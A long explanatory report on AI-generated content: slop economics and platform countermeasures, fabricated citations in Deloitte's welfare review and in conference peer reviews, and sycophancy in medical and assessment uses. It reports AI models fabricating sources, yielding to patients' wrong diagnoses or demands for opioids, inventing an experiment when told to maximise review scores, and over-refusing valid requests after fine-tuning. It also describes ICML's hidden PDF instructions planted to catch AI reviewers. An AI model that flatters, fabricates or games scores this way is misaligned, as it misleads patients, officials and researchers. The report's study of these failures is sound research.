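Makers can earn money from platforms' reward programmes, from commissions on products or by teaching others. The reported incomes allow a rough calculation. Some of the Chinese makers earned between 2,700 and 7,000 Australian dollars (AUD) a month. Fifty videos a week is about 217 a month, so a maker with that output and income would earn about AUD 12 to 32 per video. Most of this probably comes from a few hits. Suppose that one video in 20 brings in all the money. At the lower income, each hit is then worth about AUD 250, and the maker breaks even when:

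p × R = c

A producer breaks even when pR = c, where p is the share of videos that become hits, R is the income from a hit and c is the cost of making one video. If a hit earns AUD 250 and an AI video costs AUD 2, one hit in 125 is enough to break even. If a filmed video costs AUD 100, two in every five must be hits.

The formula has no term for accuracy, but fact-checking would raise c. Half an hour of it at AUD 30 an hour would add AUD 15 to the cost of each video, which is more than the average video earns at the lower income and about half what it earns at the higher one. Unless accuracy attracts more viewers, a maker who checks facts will earn less than one who doesn't.

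Creators can also make up for content that people like less by posting more of it. In *Scale over Preference*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed one channel of a Chinese video platform with over 400 million daily users. They compared 2,497 creators who had adopted the platform's AI tool with similar creators who hadn't. The AI users posted more videos and received about as many views in total. But in 47,288 matched pairs of viewings, people were 7.6 percentage points less likely to watch an AI video past a minimum length, and 2.7 points less likely to finish it. Four of the researchers work for the video company Kuaishou. Creators who adopt AI may also differ from others in ways that matching does not capture.

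Selection by views may also favour false content. In *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe*, the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback compared accounts by the number of interactions each post received per 1,000 followers. Low-credibility accounts got about 11 times as many as high-credibility ones on YouTube and about twice as many on TikTok, with no significant difference on LinkedIn. These figures cover human-made posts as well as AI ones, and low-credibility accounts may get more interactions because they choose more exciting subjects. A more direct test would compare the accuracy of the formats that makers of AI content keep with the accuracy of those they drop.

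### How common AI content is

One of the highest estimates of how much AI slop appears in feeds comes from Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report*. Kapwing, which sells video-editing tools, opened a new TikTok account and classed 294 of the first 500 videos (59%) as slop, though a heading in the report gives the share as one in three. The test used a single account, and Kapwing counted any video with obvious AI visuals as slop, even if it was well made.

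Two independent organisations have published lower figures, but they measured different things. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European non-profit AI Forensics, examined search results. Science Feedback had professional fact-checkers examine posts on topics of public interest, in samples weighted towards posts that more people had seen.

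| Source | Date | TikTok sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kapwing | May 2026 | First 500 videos on one new account | 59% slop |
| Kapwing | May 2026 | 10,742 videos from popular tags | 57% slop in the children's category, 34% in health, under 2% in fitness, music and fashion |
| Stanusch and colleagues | June 2025 | Top 30 search results for 13 hashtags in three EU countries | About 25% with AI imagery |
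| Science Feedback | October 2025 | Posts on public-interest topics in four EU countries | 25% with misinformation, of which 24% contained AI images or video |

None of these samples represents TikTok as a whole. Search results may differ from the main feed, and Stanusch and colleagues chose hashtags such as #trump and #health. On Instagram, the same searches returned only 13 posts with AI imagery.

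Science Feedback's two percentages give the best indication of how much AI content is false. Multiplying them suggests that about 6% of the TikTok posts it sampled, and about 2% of the YouTube posts, were misinformation with AI images or video. About three quarters of the misinformation on TikTok contained no AI visuals. But the measure covers only images and video, so it misses scripts that a language model wrote for a human presenter.

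A small number of accounts can reach a very large audience. AI Forensics' *Prompt, Upload, Repeat* identifies 354 TikTok accounts that automate much of their production. They had published over 43,000 posts and collected 4.5 billion views, an average of about 105,000 per post, though a few very popular posts may account for much of the total.

### AI doctors selling supplements

404 Media's *Inside an AI TikTok Shop Slop Factory That Shills Supplements* describes how AI videos are made to sell health supplements. Harry Chang, a content creator from New Zealand, explained on YouTube how he made a video promoting a liver product from Rosabella. He copied the script from another account and changed it to suggest that people in Asia or Africa had long used the supplement. He then generated two women, one of them speaking on a stage, and gave the speaker an artificial voice.

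The video got 1.3 million views, and Chang said it earned him $67,420. That would be about $52 per 1,000 views, but Chang was also teaching others the method, so the figure helped advertise it. Makers like Chang earn a commission on each sale, so their income depends on viewers believing the videos as well as watching them. Chang recommended presenters who looked as old as the intended customers, because older people seem wiser and more credible.

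A competitor, Humann, sued Rosabella's parent company, Ambrosia Brands, in February 2026. It alleges that Ambrosia directed and influenced hundreds of TikTok videos and advertisements, many with fictitious AI doctors who made unfounded medical claims. Ambrosia replied in court that Humann had not plausibly shown that Ambrosia induced or materially contributed to the actions of the people who made them. Rosabella had earlier told 404 Media that it did not use AI-generated accounts to promote its products. A job advertisement linked to the company sought an editor to make ten AI videos a day from "preset scripts and styles".

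The New York Times found hundreds of similar advertisements, according to EMARKETER's *AI doctor fakes and phony wellness influencers fuel health scam ads*. Some falsely claimed that supplements worked better than prescription drugs for certain diseases. An older woman with an autoimmune condition bought one of Rosabella's products. People who believe such claims may stop taking medicine they need. Li and Banks quote a Reddit user whose parents did this after seeing AI-generated advertisements.

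The US Food and Drug Administration has also recalled a Rosabella product over drug-resistant salmonella. Successful videos put the product into more homes, though honest advertising would not have prevented the contamination.

In Chang's example, he added the claim about Asia and Africa himself, so it was not fabricated by a model. A more accurate model would have kept the claim unless it refused to produce the video. AI made it cheap to give the claim a convincing speaker and to produce more versions once it sold.

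### Arguments for tolerating AI content

Much AI content carries no such risk. A cartoon dragon, a decorative background or a rough draft for a film scene makes few or no factual claims, and many people enjoy such things. The Star's *AI rewrites China's drama scene* (2025) describes a fantasy series made almost entirely with AI that had over 50 million views. Chinese companies released about 128,000 short dramas in the first quarter of 2026, 95% of them AI-generated, according to industry association figures reported by Sixth Tone. Makers can enjoy the work too. Mark Lawrence I Garilao, who makes AI videos of kittens, told Michigan Public (2025) that it is creative and fun.

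Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Slop Matters* that people want many things that are too specialised for anyone to produce at a profit, and that AI lowers the cost enough to supply them. One of their examples is a video of a member of your family dancing in their underwear, which would mean little to anyone outside the family.

Kommers and colleagues also argue that critics have been wrong about popular culture before. In 1939 the critic Clement Greenberg dismissed Norman Rockwell's pictures and the songs of Tin Pan Alley as kitsch. Rockwell now has his own museum, and the songs are part of the Great American Songbook. Kommers and colleagues mainly argue that researchers should study how people use slop. They don't claim that all of it is good, and they note that dictators can use it for propaganda.

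### Arguments against

In *Why AI Slop Matters, but Not Like That*, Nishal, Sax and Kieslich (2026) reply that the family video is a poor example of slop, which Kommers and colleagues define partly by mass production and a lack of communicative intent. A child who makes a video of their father has a particular joke in mind. The example also leaves out whether the father agreed to appear.

Nishal and colleagues also question the demand for this content. Platforms design their apps to keep people watching, so a high view count may partly reflect that design rather than what people already wanted. The history of kitsch doesn't show which new forms deserve a second look, since it could also be used to defend spam.

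Their strongest objection is that large quantities of AI content can make human work harder to find or pay for. The evidence is mixed. On the Chinese platform, Shi and colleagues found that new AI videos reached fewer people when makers uploaded more of them, while viewers still watched about as much of each video overall, so the ranking system seems to have protected viewers from some of the excess. However, Gizmodo's *As That Whole Tilly Norwood Thing Peters Out* cites background actors who said they had lost most of their work, and one company that put the cost of an AI drama at 10% of the cost of one with human actors.

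AI content can also weaken trust in accurate posts, because false reports can look just like real ones. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes more than two dozen channels that imitated news programmes and occasionally reported invented events. Viewers who know about such channels may start to doubt real footage.

### Where mistakes matter

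The political scientist Emily Thorson, quoted in Maxwell School's *Thorson Weighs in on How People Feel About AI Slop*, says that people looking for entertainment care only whether a video is entertaining, while people trying to learn may find AI content more of a problem.

Social media feeds mix entertainment with informational videos, and some entertainment also makes factual claims, so people can pick up false beliefs while they are only looking for fun. Kapwing found a counting lesson for small children, with characters from *Sesame Street*, in which the numbers didn't match the cookies on screen. It also describes *Chloe VS History*, in which an AI presenter visits the past. The maker wants to bring history to life, but viewers have complained about inaccuracies in the AI-written scripts.

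A more useful test is therefore whether a viewer could reasonably believe a claim, and what would happen if they acted on it. Viewers are very unlikely to mistake the dragon series for fact. A mistake in a history video misleads people but rarely injures anyone, while a false claim that a supplement can replace a medicine may do serious harm. View counts don't distinguish between these cases. Telling viewers that a realistic scene is invented can make the video harmless, but a similar disclosure doesn't correct false medical advice.

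### Labels and filters

Platforms have promised to label AI content, partly by reading hidden data that AI tools attach to their files. In 2026, a journalist posted more than 200 AI images and videos to five platforms for Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since the first audit the previous October.

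Labels are less common on misinformation, the content that most needs a warning. Science Feedback found a visible label on only 16.5% of the AI misinformation in its samples. Some disclosures are also easy to miss. Stanusch and colleagues point out that TikTok lets makers disclose AI use with a hashtag, which viewers may see only after opening the full description. Even a label that works perfectly shows only that AI was used, so it doesn't help viewers distinguish a harmless video of a dragon from a deceptive one of a fake doctor.

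TikTok also announced a trial of a control that lets users choose how much AI content they see, according to Indicator's *Good news on the AI slop front* (2025). The control helps people who dislike AI content, but people who trust the fake doctors have no reason to use it.

### Lost payments and removals

YouTube has tried to make some of this content unprofitable. In July 2025 YouTube renamed its rule against repetitious videos and clarified that it covers mass-produced ones. A year later, it listed three kinds of video that cannot earn money under the rule, as Tubefilter (2026) reports:

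- generic or repetitive videos
- unsatisfying or off-putting videos
- AI personas that discuss sensitive topics

Net Influencer's *YouTube's Trust & Safety Chief Details Three Categories of Content* gives health care, finance and legal issues as examples of sensitive topics. The sensitive-topics category comes closest to separating harmless from risky content, because it depends on the subject as well as the use of AI. YouTube said the list only explained existing rules.

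Science Feedback's October 2025 data suggest that the payment rules had many gaps. About 81% of eligible low-credibility YouTube channels appeared to earn money, compared with 90% of high-credibility ones. The data predate YouTube's clearer list, and many of the low-credibility channels may not have used AI. Withholding advertising money also has little effect on makers like Chang, who earn commissions from sales.

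YouTube has removed channels too. Net Influencer's *YouTube Removes Major AI Slop Channels* reports Kapwing's finding that 16 of the 100 most-subscribed AI slop channels had lost all their videos. Those 16 channels had 4.7 billion views and estimated earnings of $9.8 million a year. Fstoppers' *How a Google Machine Terminated 130,000 AI Slop YouTube Channels* describes a paper by Google researchers on a system that finds groups of related channels. The system terminated 130,000 channels in six months. Targeting whole groups makes sense when makers run many accounts. However, the number of removals doesn't show whether viewers see less slop, since makers can easily open new channels.

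Stricter enforcement can also affect legitimate creators. *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026) reports complaints from people who make their own videos but never show their faces. YouTube was also testing surveys that ask viewers to identify slop. These might help find dull or irritating videos, but a viewer who believes a false health claim is unlikely to report the video.

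### LinkedIn's button

LinkedIn also relies on user reports. In July 2026 it began testing a "seems like AI slop" option for reporting posts and removed some of its own AI-writing features, according to Bell (2026, *LinkedIn is testing a 'seems like AI slop' reporting tool*). Within weeks, members had used the option more than a million times, and LinkedIn said the option was working.

Many people have clicked LinkedIn's "seems like AI slop" button, which shows that they dislike such posts but not that the button has made them rarer. In TechRadar's opinion piece *Over a million people have clicked LinkedIn's "seems like AI slop" button*, a columnist asked why his feed was still full of them. According to TechSpot's *People have clicked the "Seems like AI slop" button on LinkedIn* (2026), members can use the button both for posts they think AI wrote and for posts that look like low-effort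 automated content. They could therefore report an accurate post that AI helped to write and overlook a polished false one. LinkedIn could test the button by hiding flagged posts from a random group of members and having independent reviewers compare the accuracy and quality of that group's feeds with other members' feeds.

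## Fabricated material in professional reports and peer reviews

AI fabrications have turned up in reports commissioned by government departments and in peer reviews for scientific conferences. People can scroll past a bad post, but departments usually act on reports they have paid for, and conferences rely on reviews to accept or reject papers. Nobody wrote these documents to attract views or votes, so they are a good test of how much false AI content can be explained by engagement signals.

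### Deloitte's report on welfare penalties

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review its Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software for penalising welfare recipients who miss obligations such as appointments. The contract was originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte delivered its 237-page final report in July 2025.

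Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, found the errors. As Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, recounts, the report cited a book by Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university, with a title outside Crawford's field. Rudge had never heard of it and immediately suspected that an AI had invented it. A journalist at the Australian Financial Review then took a growing list of errors to the government. Emails released by DEWR include these:

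- two books by Crawford that don't exist, one of which the report cited six times
- an article by Carolyn Adams that doesn't exist, supposedly from a 2012 law journal
- a real article by Terry Carney under the wrong title
- a quotation from a judge that does not appear in the court orders, cited to paragraphs that the orders do not contain
- a case number, used three times, that belongs to an unrelated migration case

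The invented quotation appeared in the report's account of Deanna Amato's legal challenge to a welfare debt that the government had calculated automatically. According to the quotation, officials need evidence before they reduce someone's entitlements. Including it was a serious mistake in a review of whether an automated welfare system follows the law.

### What Deloitte used AI for

Deloitte described three uses of AI in a letter to the Department of Finance in September 2025. DEWR had agreed to the first, a ChatGPT-based tool for analysing the system's software code. Just before delivery, Deloitte's staff also used AI to shorten a summary of the Amato case and to "complete and format citations". They gave the AI their source list, draft citations and a style guide. One of their tools ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, both already old models by then.

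By this account, the false references came from a clerical task at the end of the project. That is plausible for Carney's article, where the author, journal and year were right, but less convincing for the others. Deloitte replaced the invented book attributed to Crawford with the same co-written chapter all six times, although the original footnotes cited pages as far apart as 45 and 125. It replaced Adams's article, supposedly about social security, with one about the structure of the Australian Information Commissioner's office. If the AI had only garbled genuine entries, the replacements should have fitted the footnotes better. This doesn't show how the false entries arose, but it suggests that formatting was not the whole problem.

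At first, Deloitte told DEWR on 22 August that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list. Five days later the journalist asked about the court quotation, and Deloitte eventually rewrote its summary of the case. In a letter released by DEWR, a senior official complained that Deloitte had apologised for the errors without telling the department that AI had caused them.

The same official demanded that Deloitte return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the original contract value, and Deloitte repaid it. Deloitte (2025) apologised in October and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

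### Whether the recommendations stood

Deloitte insisted the corrections left its findings and recommendations unchanged. The government kept the report, and DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) says work on the most urgent problems has begun. DEWR published a further corrected version in February 2026. According to Graphic Online's *Deloitte to pay money back after using AI to write $440,000 report*, Rudge also hesitated to call the whole report illegitimate because its conclusions match other evidence.

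This defence works fairly well for the software analysis, which doesn't depend on law journals, but less well for the legal and policy arguments. If Deloitte could swap one source for another without changing a conclusion, the conclusion was probably never based on the original source, and the footnote gave readers a false impression of the research behind that conclusion.

### How many peer reviews AI writes

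In peer review, researchers score and comment on each other's papers, and senior researchers called area chairs use the reviews to help decide which papers to accept. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference, is easier to study than most because it publishes its reviews.

*Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) gives the best-known estimate. Pangram sells AI detectors, and its software classed 15,899 of the reviews for ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated. Over half of all the reviews showed some AI involvement. To estimate the error rate, Emi ran the detector on reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and it classed none of them as fully AI-generated.

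That test doesn't cover a reviewer who reads the paper, forms an opinion and asks a chatbot to write it up. Duarte, Tufts and colleagues (2026), in *Sem-Detect*, tried to separate such reviews from those in which AI also supplied the opinions. Their method uses the fact that AI models tend to make the same points about a paper, while people make more varied ones. It has four steps:

1. AI models write three reviews of the same paper, with the same overall score as the review in question.
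2. Another model splits all the reviews into single claims.
3. Software measures how close each claim in the suspect review is in meaning to the nearest claim in the AI reviews.
4. A classifier combines these results with measures of wording and decides whether the review is human, human but polished by AI, or fully AI-generated.

One of the measures is simple to write down:

matched share = claims with a close match in an AI review / all claims in the suspect review

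In tests, the method misclassified fewer than 3.5% of AI-polished human reviews as AI-generated. For a sample of ICLR 2026 papers, it labelled 5% of reviews as AI-generated, compared with 24% for Pangram's detector.

The gap may mean that many reviews with AI wording contain a person's judgement. But Duarte and colleagues' method also misses some AI reviews. When they set it to wrongly flag only one in 1,000 human reviewers, it caught 76% of the AI reviews. Correcting for that miss rate would raise the 5% estimate only to about 7%, though the method may do worse with models and prompts it was not trained on. AI therefore probably supplied the judgement as well as the words in between 5% and 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews.

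The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used a more direct test in 2026. Some reviewers had agreed not to use AI at all. The organisers hid instructions in each paper's PDF telling any AI that read it to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was below one in ten billion. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that 795 reviews by these reviewers contained evidence of AI use. It puts the chance of even one false accusation across all the reviews at 0.0001.

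Those 795 reviews were about 1% of all ICML reviews. The figure is a minimum because it leaves out reviewers who had permission to use AI, and anyone who knew of the trick could easily avoid it. AI did not necessarily write the whole of each review.

### Scores and substance

Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that fully AI-generated reviews at ICLR 2026 gave an average score of about 4.4, compared with 4.1 for fully human ones. Emi suggests that sycophancy may explain the difference. If so, the AI reviewers' bias towards approval would be affecting which research gets published.

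The evidence for this is weak. Reviewers who rely on AI may differ from others in expertise or in the papers they review. *MELD* (2026), which describes another detector, found almost no difference in earlier years. After adjustment, reviews that the detector flagged were 0.5 percentile points more generous at ICLR 2024 and 0.7 points harsher at ICLR 2025.

AI models give much higher scores than human reviewers when left to choose the score. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, had AI models review 60 ICLR papers. GPT-5.1 gave an average score of 7.3 and Claude 6.1, while the human average was 4.3. The gap is much smaller in real reviews, which suggests that people who submit AI reviews often choose the score themselves or steer the model towards a lower one.

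Baumann and colleagues also compared how well human and AI review scores matched the conference's final decisions. In pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average human score about 82% of the time and the higher average AI score about 71% of the time. This doesn't prove that the human reviewers judged the papers better, because area chairs saw the scores before deciding and may have discounted reviews that looked AI-written. Most papers probably also had more human reviews than AI ones, and an average of several scores is more reliable than a single score.

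The AI reviews were longer, averaging 507 words against 424, and slightly more alike. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, a researcher's blog post, collects some of the worst cases. One reviewer complained of too much empty space in a paper, probably because the AI had failed to read the figures, according to the post. Another insisted that information was missing when it was there.

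AI reviews can also be useful. Another conference, AAAI, supplied official AI reviews alongside human ones in 2026. Baumann and colleagues cite a survey in which participants preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors. But participants also thought the AI reviews were more likely to contain technical errors of their own.

### How the conferences responded

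ICLR already required reviewers to disclose AI use and take responsibility for the result when it warned in November 2025 that reviewers who posted false claims or invented references could have their own papers rejected. It ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs when both classed a review as entirely AI-generated. The area chairs then judged the review's quality themselves, which a detector can't do.

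ICML deleted the 795 reviews that broke its rule and rejected 497 papers submitted by the reviewers responsible, regardless of the quality of the reviews. It also randomly assigned some reviewers to a strict or permissive AI policy to compare the outcomes, according to ICML's *LLM Policy*. A randomised comparison would be much better evidence about scores than the existing studies, which compare reviewers who chose to use AI with those who did not.

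### Why models guess

Models can fabricate even without being optimised for engagement. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model will make some errors even if all its training text is accurate, because facts such as a little-known person's birthday follow no pattern that it could learn. The paper also argues that later training doesn't teach models to admit ignorance because most popular tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong one or "I don't know", so guessing earns a higher score than admitting ignorance.

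Let p be the chance that a guess is right and c the number of points a wrong answer costs. The average score from guessing is:

p − (1 − p) × c

"I don't know" scores zero. For a guess with a 20% chance of being right, the results are:

| Cost of a wrong answer | Average score from guessing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | Guess |
| 0.25 | 0 | No difference |
| 1 | −0.60 | "I don't know" |

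When a model has a 20% chance of being right, guessing therefore raises its expected score if the penalty for an error is less than a quarter of a point. With no penalty, a model that guesses on 100 such questions gains 20 points and makes 80 false statements. In general, guessing raises the expected score when the probability of being right, p, is greater than c / (1 + c), where c is the penalty, so a one-point penalty makes guessing worthwhile only above 50% confidence.

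The penalty for wrong answers can change how much better one model looks than another. In the SimpleQA results given earlier, GPT-4o got 44% of questions right and 52% wrong, while GPT-5 got 46% right and 47% wrong. GPT-5 leads by two points per 100 questions if there is no penalty, and by seven (−1 to −8) if each wrong answer loses a point.

This scoring rewards only correct answers and doesn't depend on anyone's taste or approval, yet it still encourages false answers. The automatic reward for summing prime numbers, described in the first section, has the same weakness, because the model scores no lower for a wrong total than for admitting that it can't find the answer.

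### What approval can and cannot explain

The Deloitte errors fit this account better than sycophancy. Staff were asking the AI to complete citations, not asking whether a theory was right or hoping for praise. A model that has learned to fill gaps will tend to produce a plausible author, title and year. However, the cause of these errors is still an inference, because nobody has rerun the task on models trained with and without approval signals.

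Training for approval can help explain why the false text was convincing. The earlier studies of raters and reward models found that a confident wrong answer can score higher than a hesitant correct one. Training on such scores could have made the models less likely to leave a gap or add a warning, either of which would have alerted Deloitte's staff. But a model can also learn the form of a confident legal citation just by imitating law journals.

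One experiment links approval and fabrication more closely. Baumann and colleagues told language models to rewrite the 60 papers to get the highest possible review score, and the rewrites raised scores from AI reviewers by an average of 0.45 points. The researchers inspected five papers that had gained at least a point and found mostly changes of style, but one now included an experiment that had never taken place, with invented accuracy figures. The aim of a high score may not have been the only cause, because the instructions also asked the model to add missing content and it could not run experiments. A comparison with rewrites that did not aim for a high score would help to separate the effects of the two instructions.

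Neither approval nor guessing explains why people passed the text on. Deloitte told the Department of Finance that its staff had checked the AI's output and corrected some errors but missed others. Conference reviewers often have too many papers and little time. Better models would make fewer errors, but people who submit AI text unread would still pass on the rest.

### What checking catches

A model that can search the web can look up a reference instead of guessing, but it still makes mistakes. In OpenAI's August 2025 tests of GPT-5 with web browsing allowed, about 12% of the standard model's answers to typical ChatGPT prompts contained at least one major factual error, as did about 5% of the reasoning version's. These figures include all kinds of factual error, so the rate of fabrication should be lower. OpenAI has since reported that newer models are significantly more accurate.

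Whether a person catches the remaining errors depends on what they check. Three days before Deloitte delivered its report, DEWR sent the firm a list of 12 problems with the footnotes and references. Nine were broken links and three concerned page numbers. The invented books attributed to Crawford had no links, so checking links could not expose them.

After the press reports, the department checked every footnote. It flagged more than 40 entries in the final report and could not find the source for about 20 of them. Some of those may be real documents that are hard to find, such as an old government factsheet. The check also missed errors. Officials marked the same Carney article as accurate in both of Deloitte's documents, although each document listed a different journal for it.

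ICLR used software to look for false references in submitted papers by checking each reference against several databases and web search results. In its retrospective, ICLR reports that the software raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. At least three people therefore looked at a flagged paper before the conference rejected it.

Each kind of error in the Deloitte report needs a different check:

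| Error | Check that would find it |
|---|---|
| A book that doesn't exist | Search a library catalogue or ask the author |
| The case number of an unrelated case | Open the case under that number |
| An invented quotation from a real case | Search the judgment for the words |
| A real article that may not support the point | Read the article and compare the arguments |

Software can do most of the first three. The last needs judgement, and people may disagree about the result. The journalist pointed out that Deloitte had cited Carney in support of a modular computer system, although Carney's article argued against overly restrictive conditions on welfare. Deloitte called the objection "misguided" and said that a modular system would allow more flexible treatment of individual cases. Correcting the article's title did not settle the dispute.

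## AI used to judge patients, students and applicants

AI output can decide a person's case when a doctor, examiner or recruiter relies on it for a diagnosis, a mark or a shortlist. The false references in Deloitte's review of a penalty system did not decide any individual's case. Some errors in AI assessments of people occur because the AI agrees with the person being assessed, some because it favours polished writing and some because it fabricates information, and each cause needs a different remedy.

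### Medical requests based on a false premise

Acetaminophen (paracetamol in Europe) and Tylenol are the same drug, so nobody can truthfully explain why one is safer than the other. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) sent five models 50 requests for such explanations, each treating one drug's generic and brand names as different drugs. The researchers knew from earlier work that the models could match such names almost perfectly.

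Three of the models complied every time, and Llama 3 8B did so 94% of the time. The researchers then added two hints to the prompt, one allowing the model to refuse and the other telling it to recall how the two names were related.

| Model | Refused the plain request | Refused with both hints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 62% |
| Llama 3 70B | 42% | 92% |

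With both hints, Llama 3 8B refused 66% of the requests without giving the correct reason. The second hint is also impractical outside an experiment, because whoever writes the prompt must know in advance which fact the user got wrong.

Fine-tuning worked more broadly. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B on 300 illogical requests paired with clear refusals, then tested them on requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training data. GPT-4o mini's refusal rate rose from 12% to 100%, and Llama's from 30% to 99%. Scores on general and medical knowledge tests hardly changed. However, after training, GPT-4o mini complied with only 15 of 20 reasonable requests, and Llama with 12. Chen and colleagues consider this acceptable because the models explained their refusals, but refusing a quarter or more of valid requests would be a nuisance in a clinic.

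A change of prompt was enough for GPT-4 to give the right answer, so missing knowledge did not cause these errors. Chen and colleagues call them sycophancy, but the models may simply have learned to follow instructions, since the users in the test expressed no feelings and asked for no praise. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

### Diagnoses that change when the patient objects

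The models in that study are now old, but newer ones still give way to patients. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,391 medical cases. Each model read a description of the symptoms and ranked the five most likely diagnoses. Another language model, playing the patient, then insisted three times on a wrong diagnosis without adding new symptoms. The tested model updated its list after each reply.

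On average, the models moved the diagnosis the patient suggested to the top of the list in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when it was close to the right answer. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which their makers offer to free users, did better in these close cases, at 10.7% and 15.7%. Some models accepted diseases that the researchers had made up. Gemma-3-27B did so half the time, GPT-5.6 Luna 2.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 never.

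The models also changed their leading diagnosis in 65% of conversations on average when the patient expressed mild doubt and suggested no alternative. The facts of the case had not changed, though a patient's doubt can be a good reason to look at a case again. On cases adapted from medical exams, every model became less accurate when the patient argued for a close alternative. Accuracy fell by between 11.3 and 31.9 percentage points, with drops of about 12 points for both Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna.

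Manoranjan and colleagues turned off the models' extended reasoning, which might have changed the results, and their patients used more medical terms than most people would. They also cite a real case reported by the New York Times. Joe Riley, who had leukaemia, came to believe through an AI that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make it worse. He refused the treatment until it was too late.

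Patients can also press for treatment they don't need. *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models with simulated patients who demanded a brain scan for an ordinary headache, antibiotics for a viral infection or opioids for back pain. The models were told to be empathetic and follow the medical guidelines. They gave in to 44% of the demands for scans, 38% of those for antibiotics and 27% of those for opioids. Rates for individual models ranged from 0% to 100%, and neither size nor release date reliably predicted them. Two models never gave in, so an instruction to be empathetic doesn't have to stop a model from refusing.

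Doctors also order unnecessary tests when patients pressure them. Peng and colleagues did not put doctors through the same conversations, so their results can't show whether the average model is worse than doctors.

### Invented and softened statements in case notes

Many doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to an appointment and draft the notes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-month trial at a Californian health system in 2024. Doctors checked 356 draft notes from their own appointments. They found omissions in 18% and invented content in 11.5%. In 5.3% of the notes, an error could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft wrongly said that a patient had diabetes, and another added an instruction to start taking aspirin for ankle pain.

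If the checked notes were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 notes in the trial contained an error that serious before editing. Doctors left 15% of the notes with editing data unchanged. Those notes may not have needed changes, since two thirds of the checked notes had no reported fault. But individual doctors changed, on average, between 1.9% and 69.3% of the words, which suggests that some checked much more closely than others.

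Error rates look lower when researchers count sentences instead of notes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation in which 1.47% of 12,999 sentences contained a fabrication. If such errors were independent, about a quarter of 20-sentence notes would contain at least one.

An approval signal probably did not cause most of these errors. Dutch cardiologists report in *Transforming Cardiology with AI* that their scribe misheard the stomach medicine pantoprazole as "plantenzorg", Dutch for "plant care". It also wrote "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had talked about cancer treatment, probably because such advice often follows such a history in medical records. But polished writing may make these errors harder to notice. *For the record*, a review of the research, found that AI notes score well for organisation and thoroughness and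 that reviewers often prefer them, although the notes can omit or invent details that matter to treatment.

Social workers report similar problems with AI transcription. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British think tank, spoke to 39 of them. One caught a draft that described suicidal thoughts the client had never mentioned, according to Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*. Others had seen wrong names and an irrelevant conversation about a cat end up in a child's file.

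A softened statement can be as dangerous as an invented one. *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), by OVIC, the information commissioner for the Australian state of Victoria, describes a court report on a young child whose parents faced charges over sexual offences. The allegations against the father involved one of the child's dolls, but the report, which a worker had drafted with ChatGPT, listed the doll among the parents' strengths, as evidence that they had provided "age-appropriate toys". The error did not change the outcome of the case. OVIC ordered the department responsible to block ChatGPT and similar tools for child protection staff until November 2026.

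That wording resembles the positive tone that training for approval can produce, but "age-appropriate toys" is also a stock phrase in reports on parenting, and a single document isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Rickman (2025) used a more informative method in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, making male and female versions of the care records of 617 older people and having models summarise both. Google's Gemma played down women's needs more often than men's. Words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" appeared more often in the summaries about men, according to LSE, Rickman's university. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. The records were otherwise identical and no user was expressing a view, so Gemma's bias was not a response to the user.

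### How closely AI marks match human marks

Students rarely get to argue with an AI marker, so the greater risk in education is that it rewards the wrong features of their writing. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, had 22 models mark essays by American school pupils on a scale from 1 to 6. They measured agreement with human markers using quadratic weighted kappa (QWK):

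QWK = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / 25

Oᵢⱼ is the number of essays that a person marked i and the model marked j. Eᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance, and wᵢⱼ is the penalty for the disagreement. A gap of two marks counts four times as much as a gap of one. As with Cohen's kappa, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

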